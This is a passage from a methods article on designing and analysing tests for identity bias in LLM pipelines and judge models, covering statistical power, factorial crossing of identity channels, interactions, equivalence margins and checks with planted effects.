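With one run per cell, pairing cuts the two-arm test from about 1,225 runs to 540 and the interaction test from 4,900 to 1,960. For a fixed number of runs, adding a new item is always more useful than rerunning an old one. Repeats help when items are scarce or hard to write, but even with unlimited repeats, the two-arm test needs at least 49 items. The effect varies so much between statements that, under these assumptions, thirty statements, the number in TRUST, could never reliably detect an average effect of 0.04.

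Recent findings on repeating benchmark questions appear to conflict. On MMLU, Messing found that running each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for more questions and, once those ran out, more wordings. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that averaging over repeats can greatly increase statistical power. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for a significant result if the analyst neither pairs the models' results by question nor averages over repeats. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

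Messing estimated average accuracy, where differences in difficulty between questions account for most of the error. Wang compared two models on the same questions, so most of those differences cancelled and noise between runs made up the larger part of the remaining error. An identity test is closer to Wang's case because it compares two versions of one pipeline, often on a fixed set of items.

The simplest correct analysis is to average each item's runs within each cell, calculate the effect for each item, and find the standard error from the spread of those effects. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, provides clustered standard errors and power calculations for more complicated designs. Translations or variants of the same question should count as one item.

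Young and Matthews show how much the number of items can limit a study. Their first study had 30 or 60 pairs of responses for each comparison but only six medical cases. Each case's average difference can be positive or negative, which gives 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs. The smallest possible p-value, when all six differences have the same sign, is therefore 2/64, or 0.031. No comparison could have stayed significant after a correction for the seven patient identities. An analysis that counted pairs suggested that the study could detect differences in opioid recommendations of 4 to 14 percentage points, but the intervals based on cases extended as far as −25 and +20 points.

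Their second study also tested whether using the same random seed for both patients reduces noise further. This helped for many of the models that answered directly, but it made almost no difference for 11 of the 22 configurations that accepted a seed, including every one with reasoning switched on. Pairing by item is therefore the more dependable way to reduce noise.

Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are. His example is a true-or-false test in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the noise between runs but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single run before the change. The tester would also be testing a pipeline that behaves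 differently from the one in production.

The values of s and ω have to come from data. A small pilot with two runs per cell on about thirty items is enough for rough estimates, since the differences between repeated runs give s and the extra spread in the effects across items gives ω. The pilot is worth running before fixing the size of the test set, because if ω were 0.15 instead of 0.10, a two-arm test would need at least about 110 items instead of 49, however many times the tester ran each one.

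## Estimating the effects and supporting a finding of no bias

Suppose a judge model scores drafts from 0 to 1, and the drafting model's name reaches it through a metadata field (channel A) and a signature line (channel B). A tester runs each of the four cells 100 times, using a new draft for every run so that all the scores are independent. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. They average 0.40 when the name is visible in either or both channels, and 0.30 when it is hidden in both. This is the earlier pattern of redundant channels, with noise added.

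### From four averages to a conclusion

Each cell average has a standard error of 0.25/√100 = 0.025, and the formulas in the previous section give the standard errors of the effects. An estimate is significant at the 5% level if z, the estimate divided by its standard error, is below −1.96 or above 1.96.

| Comparison | Estimate | Standard error | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-channel test of A | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | −0.07 to +0.07 |
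| One-channel test of B | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | −0.07 to +0.07 |
| All-hidden test | +0.10 | 0.035 | 2.8 | +0.03 to +0.17 |
| Main effect of A | +0.05 | 0.025 | 2.0 | +0.001 to +0.099 |
| Main effect of B | +0.05 | 0.025 | 2.0 | +0.001 to +0.099 |
| Interaction I | −0.10 | 0.050 | −2.0 | −0.198 to −0.002 |

A tester who ran only the one-channel tests would report two effects of zero. The all-hidden test shows that the name matters, but the usual summary of a crossed experiment, two main effects and an interaction, gives only weak evidence here. Each of the three has a p-value of 0.046. None is significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which requires a p-value below 0.017, so a careful analyst could conclude that identity has no effect.

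The claim "identity has no effect in any channel" means that all four true averages are equal. A joint test checks this directly by measuring how far the cells lie from their overall average, which is 0.375. Three cells are 0.025 above it and one is 0.075 below. In units of the standard error, those distances are 1, 1, 1 and 3, and the sum of their squares is

χ² = 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12

If the true averages were equal, χ² would exceed 7.81 in 5% of experiments and 12 in only 0.7%. A χ² of 12 is therefore strong evidence against equality, even though the two main effects and the interaction are each only weak evidence. Squaring and adding their z-values also gives 12 (4 + 4 + 4), because the three estimates are statistically independent in a balanced experiment. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, a historical review by Walwyn, Kingkaew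 and colleagues (2026), says that Yates pointed out this independence in 1935.

The next table applies the same tests to the four patterns of masking described earlier, treating those approval rates as average scores with the same noise:

| Pattern | All-hidden test, z | Main effect of A, z | Main effect of B, z | Interaction, z | Joint test, χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite additive effects | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 | 32 |
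| Redundant channels | 2.8 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 12 |
| Reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 |
| Opposite effects in different items | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The joint test can detect any pattern that changes the cell averages, but it becomes less sensitive as channels are added because it tests more possible differences at once. With five fully crossed channels, χ² averages 31 when identity has no effect, and the 5% threshold is 45. An effect that would give a z of 3 in a test planned for it raises the average χ² only to 40. The tester should therefore also plan an all-hidden test, and include it when correcting for multiple tests.

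To detect opposite effects in different items, a tester needs to test the stronger claim that identity changes no item's outcome. Dasgupta and colleagues recommend randomisation tests for this, which don't assume a particular distribution for the test statistic. The tester can shuffle the cell labels among the runs of each draft, then recalculate how far apart the cells are within drafts. If identity never matters, the spread should be similar under the true and shuffled labels. Each draft needs at least two runs per cell, because with only one, shuffling cannot change the spread.

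### One data set, three coefficients

Most analysts would fit a regression instead of subtracting averages by hand. A model with both channels and their interaction reproduces the four averages exactly, whatever numbers stand for "visible" and "hidden". As the opening section noted, though, the coefficient on A depends on those numbers:

| Coding of both channels | Coefficient on A | z | What it measures |
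|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden 0, visible 1 | +0.10 | 2.8 | Effect of A with B hidden |
| Visible 0, hidden 1 | 0 | 0 | Effect of hiding A with B visible |
| Hidden −1, visible +1, coefficient doubled | +0.05 | 2.0 | Main effect of A |

A researcher who thinks of anonymisation as the treatment will naturally code "hidden" as 1. The software then prints a coefficient of zero for each channel, although the name raises scores by 0.10. The regression is still correct, because in a model with an interaction, the coefficient on A is its effect when B is coded 0, which here means B is visible.

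Zhao and Ding use this property to estimate a weighted average of A's two simple effects. The analyst codes visible as 1 and hidden as 0, then subtracts a constant from B's code. The coefficient on A is then the weighted average, and the constant is the weight on the effect with B visible. If 80% of production drafts carry a signature, subtracting 0.8 gives 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02, the average effect of the metadata name across that traffic. The regression also gives the standard error of this average.

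### Dropping an interaction that is not significant

Analysts often test the interaction first and remove it from the model if it isn't significant. In the example, they would remove a true interaction of −0.10 in about 48% of repeated experiments.

Removing it leaves a coefficient of 0.05 for A. In a balanced design this is still a correct estimate of the main effect, as Zhao and Ding show. But the model now has only one effect for A, so readers will take 0.05 as the effect in production, where the true effect is zero. The 95% interval, from 0.001 to 0.099, excludes zero. A team could delete the metadata field expecting to remove a bias of 0.05 and find that the scores stayed the same.

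Omitting the interaction is a bigger problem when the cells are unequal in size. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) warns that omitting a term can change the estimates of the others. If the production cell had 300 runs and the other cells 100 each, the estimated effect of A in the model without the interaction would be 0.04 instead of 0.05. The estimate would change even though the pipeline had not, because the regression would put more weight on the simple effect that the tester had measured more precisely.

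Leaving out interactions is common even in good journals. In *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025) examined 27 factorial experiments published in leading economics journals between 2007 and 2017, and found that 19 left out the interactions. When they put the interactions back, more than half of those 19 experiments' results lost statistical significance. Some of that loss comes from estimating more quantities from the same data, so it does not prove that the results were false, but it shows that their significance depended on assuming no interaction.

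Medical trials show when it is reasonable to assume that effects do not interact. Walwyn and colleagues describe the ISIS-2 trial, in which researchers gave 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks streptokinase, aspirin, both or neither. The researchers wanted to know what each drug did without the other. By assuming that the drugs did not interact, they could use all the patients to estimate each effect. The statistician Richard Peto had promoted such trials in 1978 as "two independent answers for the price of one". Fisher and Yates, however, had used the same four-group design to find out whether treatments interacted. Walwyn and colleagues conclude that researchers should state which effects they want to estimate before choosing an analysis.

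For identity channels, that usually means keeping the interaction in the model whatever its p-value and reporting the simple effects with their intervals. When two channels carry the same name, there is little reason to assume they don't interact. Screening by main effects is also risky. Walwyn and colleagues describe a method for choosing the components of health programmes that examined main effects first and considered an interaction only if at least one of its components had a large main effect. This method would miss a reversal, which has no main effects. Developers of such programmes no longer recommend the method, though the reason Walwyn and colleagues give is that its replacement takes less work and can handle several outcomes.

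### Interactions that are only sums

Analysts can also find interactions that do not exist. Audits of bias against combined identities, such as Muslim women, often flag a combination when its outcome is further from the average than the outcome for either identity alone. But two effects that simply add together will always meet this criterion if they are in the same direction. If one identity adds three points and the other adds four, the combination is seven points from the average without any interaction.

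Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *LLM GerryMandering*. They wrote descriptions of 10,000 fictional Indian people, varying gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste, and had language models answer personality and mental-health questionnaires about each one. These identities, like the attributes in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, are not channels, but the statistical problem is the same. From the models' answers, the researchers built 150 synthetic data sets that kept the effect of each identity but removed every interaction, so any flag in them is false. The usual rule flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups per data set, while the researchers' own method flagged an average of 0.09.

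Their method fits a regression that gives each identity its own effect, with no interaction terms, and predicts each subgroup's average by adding the effects of its identities. The additive residual is the observed average minus this prediction. When there are many questionnaire scores, the researchers use the length of the vector of residuals, so an interaction counts equally whichever way it moves the answers.

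In the data set with redundant names, the additive predictions are the overall average, 0.375, plus or minus half of each main effect:

| Cell | Observed | Additive prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both visible | 0.40 | 0.425 | −0.025 |
| Only A visible | 0.40 | 0.375 | +0.025 |
| Only B visible | 0.40 | 0.375 | +0.025 |
| Both hidden | 0.30 | 0.325 | −0.025 |

Each of the four residuals is a quarter of the interaction in size, because a single interaction shifts all four cells. The all-hidden cell's residual is therefore no larger than the others, even though that cell looks different from the rest. Flagging the four residuals separately would count one finding four times. Rahul and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in their larger tables, where one strong subgroup also produced residuals in related subgroups.

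To test whether a subgroup's residual is larger than chance would produce, they build data sets that keep the main effects but contain no interaction, a method known as a Freedman–Lane null. They keep each person's additive prediction, randomly flip the sign of that person's residual, and add the two together. About half of the residuals in a subgroup are then positive and half negative, so any interaction cancels while the noise keeps its size. They refit the model to 2,000 such data sets and record the largest standardised subgroup residual in each. A subgroup in the real data counts as an interaction if its standardised residual exceeds 95% of these maxima, which limits the chance of any false positive to about 5%.

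Audits usually shuffle identities among people instead. This removes the main effects along with the interactions, so almost any real subgroup looks unusual compared with the shuffled data. Shuffling is a valid way to test the claim that identity has no effect, as in the randomisation test above, but not whether two effects interact.

The usual rule also misses real interactions when two effects oppose each other. Suppose one identity adds three points, the other subtracts four, and an interaction subtracts another two. The combination ends up three points below the average, which is closer than the second identity alone at four points below, so the rule flags nothing. When Rahul and colleagues planted interactions of known size, their method found 84% of them, while the usual rule with the improved null found 32%. With its own shuffled null, the usual rule found 48%, but only 6% of its flags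 were correct.

The 84% probably overstates how well the new method performs. Rahul and colleagues planted interactions in subgroups that the method had already flagged in real answers, and they acknowledge that it detects this kind of interaction well. The advantage is clearer in a simpler test, where they planted an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations in a single subgroup. When the interaction pointed in the same direction as the sum of the main effects, the two methods performed about equally, with the new one finding 38% and the usual rule 43%. When it was at a right angle to that sum, the new method found 53% and the usual rule found none.

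### Changing the scale

An earlier example showed that two effects can add in log-odds and still interact in approval rates. The tester should therefore choose a scale before seeing the results, preferably the one that matches how the outcome affects people.

Some interactions remain after any change of scale. In the example with redundant names, three cells have the same average and the fourth differs, and this stays true however the scale is relabelled. A change of scale can remove an interaction that makes an effect larger or smaller, but not one that cancels or reverses it. Masking in a one-channel test on cell averages comes from an interaction of the second kind, so changing the scale cannot remove it.

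Rounding is a change of scale that can create an interaction. In an example from Rahul and colleagues, an answer has an underlying score of 2.2, and each of two identities adds 0.2. Either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but together they give 2.6, which rounds to 3. If the underlying score starts at 2.4 instead, rounding produces 2 with neither identity, and 3 with either or both. This is the pattern of redundant channels, so a one-channel test on the rounded scores would give zero, even though the underlying effects are additive.

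Variation between runs softens these jumps, because some runs fall on each side of the boundary. Rahul and colleagues rounded synthetic data to a questionnaire's answer options. Nearly every subgroup then departed slightly from additivity, but only about three of 738 did so by enough to detect. Their method still raised a false flag in 20% of the rounded data sets, compared with 5% to 9% of the unrounded ones. The rate was 40% under the definition in their registered plan, which also counts flags for detectable departures caused by rounding as false. A tester can avoid much of the problem by asking the judge for a finer score and saving it before any code converts it into a grade.

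### What a null result has to exclude

Even without these mistakes, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence of no effect. The one-channel tests in the example gave estimates of exactly zero, but their 95% intervals include effects of up to 0.07 in either direction.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter. The tester sets a margin, such as 0.05, before the experiment. The test passes if the whole 90% interval lies between −0.05 and +0.05, which is equivalent to passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Here the interval for each one-channel test runs from −0.058 to +0.058, so neither passes, even though both estimates are zero. Each arm would need about 430 runs to have an 80% chance of passing when the true effect is zero.

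With enough runs, both one-channel tests would pass, correctly indicating that deleting either name alone makes no difference. The claim that identity has no effect in any channel requires all six pairwise differences among the four cells to lie within the margin. Comparing only production with each of the other cells isn't enough, since two cells that are each within 0.05 of production can be up to 0.10 apart. The tester does not have to correct for multiple tests, because the claim holds only if every comparison passes.

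An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and planned 36 comparisons between groups. None of the comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests.

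That headline result is weaker than it sounds. With 36 comparisons, a single result needs a p-value of about 0.0014 to remain significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons, so a tester can make a null result more likely by planning more comparisons. In lending, Black applicants received ratings 0.045 points higher than White applicants on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. This difference was about three standard errors from zero but was not significant after correction. Hiring showed a similar advantage of 0.047 points. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that their data fit a small, consistent advantage in ratings.

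They then planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would find them:

| Planted disparity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |

The analysis clearly works for large disparities, since it recovered 0.48 of a planted 0.50. But the ranking penalty in the aid study was only 0.067 positions, and at that size the test could not distinguish a planted disparity from zero. The successful recovery is therefore weak evidence about the effect in dispute.

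The equivalence tests provide the stronger evidence. Vohra and Ravikiran set the margins at the effect sizes published in the aid study, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. The first hiring sample could rule out only a ranking penalty larger than 0.174 positions. After they added 12,000 ranked applications, the bound fell to 0.052, which rules out the published penalty. They disclose that they decided on this extension after seeing the first result. In lending and triage, the smallest ranking effects the study could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of the published size remains possible. In all three fields, the ratings data rule out an advantage as large as the published one.

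A margin copied from an earlier study can be used to test whether that study's result carries over. It doesn't show that smaller effects are harmless, and the advantage in hiring ratings is about half the margin. In a pipeline test, it is better to start from the decision that depends on the score. The tester can add 0.05 to a sample of saved scores, count how many drafts cross the pass mark, and choose the margin based on how many changed decisions would be acceptable.

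### Checking the test on effects of known size

A tester can adapt planted effects to channels by writing code that reads each finished prompt and adjusts the judge's score. Suppose it adds 0.10 when the drafting model's name is present and subtracts 0.10 when the user's profile is present. A judge that otherwise ignores identity and averages 0.40 would then give these results:

| | Profile visible | Profile hidden |
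|---|---|---|
| **Name visible** | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **Name hidden** | 0.30 | 0.40 |

An all-hidden test alone finds no effect here. Given enough runs, one-channel tests and a full crossing should both recover the effects of +0.10 for the name and −0.10 for the profile. With 100 runs per cell and the same noise as before, both one-channel tests would be significant in only about 62% of experiments, while both main effects in a full crossing would be significant in about 96%.

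The code that adds the planted effect should read the prompt itself, not the experiment's record of which cell it is running. If another part of the pipeline puts a deleted name back, the planted effect will then appear in the "hidden" cell too, and the estimate will be near zero, showing that the switch is broken.

A design that passes this check may still miss redundant channels. A set of three cells, for example, can pass with opposite effects and fail with redundant ones, so it is worth planting both kinds. To plant redundant effects, the code should add the same 0.10 whether the name appears in the prompt once or twice.

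The tester should also run the production cell a second time, mixed in with the other cells, and analyse the repeat as if it were a hidden cell. The repeated visible arms in TRUST showed that we can have little confidence in an identity effect that is no larger than the difference between identical arms.

Placebo conditions serve the same purpose for other measures. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what each request was for, with "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the choices. The models picked that option for 70% of the rankings that compared racial groups in a disguised way, and for 74% of placebo rankings, in which all the names came from one group. When the models had to describe the purpose in their own words, the rate for disguised rankings was 2%. The 70% rate therefore came mostly from the list of choices rather than from the models recognizing the test.

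Another of their checks revealed an error in their experiment. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower than White applicants. The schedule for that part of the study had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 in the main experiment, while those paired with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of race differed between wordings by −0.01. Refusals can cause the same error in a channel test by leaving different items in each cell.

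Finally, the outcome must be able to change. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) audited eight AI platforms used to screen résumés and found that several that appeared relatively unbiased could not tell relevant experience from irrelevant. A judge that gives every draft 0.80 will pass any test for identity bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found a milder version of this problem when they asked models to rank four copies of one application under different names and allowed ties. The models returned a tie every time, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race specifically. A tester can check a judge by adding serious errors to a few drafts and confirming that their scores fall.

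### A checklist for claims of no bias

These questions apply to any report that an LLM pipeline has no identity bias:

1. Which channels did the testers hide, and did they check whether the models could still recover the identity?
2. Which cells did they run? One-channel tests can miss redundant names, and an all-hidden test can miss opposite effects.
3. Did every run produce an outcome, and did every cell contain the same items?
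4. Did the testers look for effects that differ between items, question types or models, or only at averages?
5. If they used a regression, which coding did they use, and did they keep the interactions?
6. Did they set a margin in advance, and do the intervals for all the relevant differences lie inside it?
7. Did the test recover planted effects as small as that margin, including opposite and redundant ones?
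8. How much did two identical arms differ?
9. Does the outcome change when the quality of the work changes?
10. Does the claim go beyond the models, tasks and combinations of channels that the testers ran?
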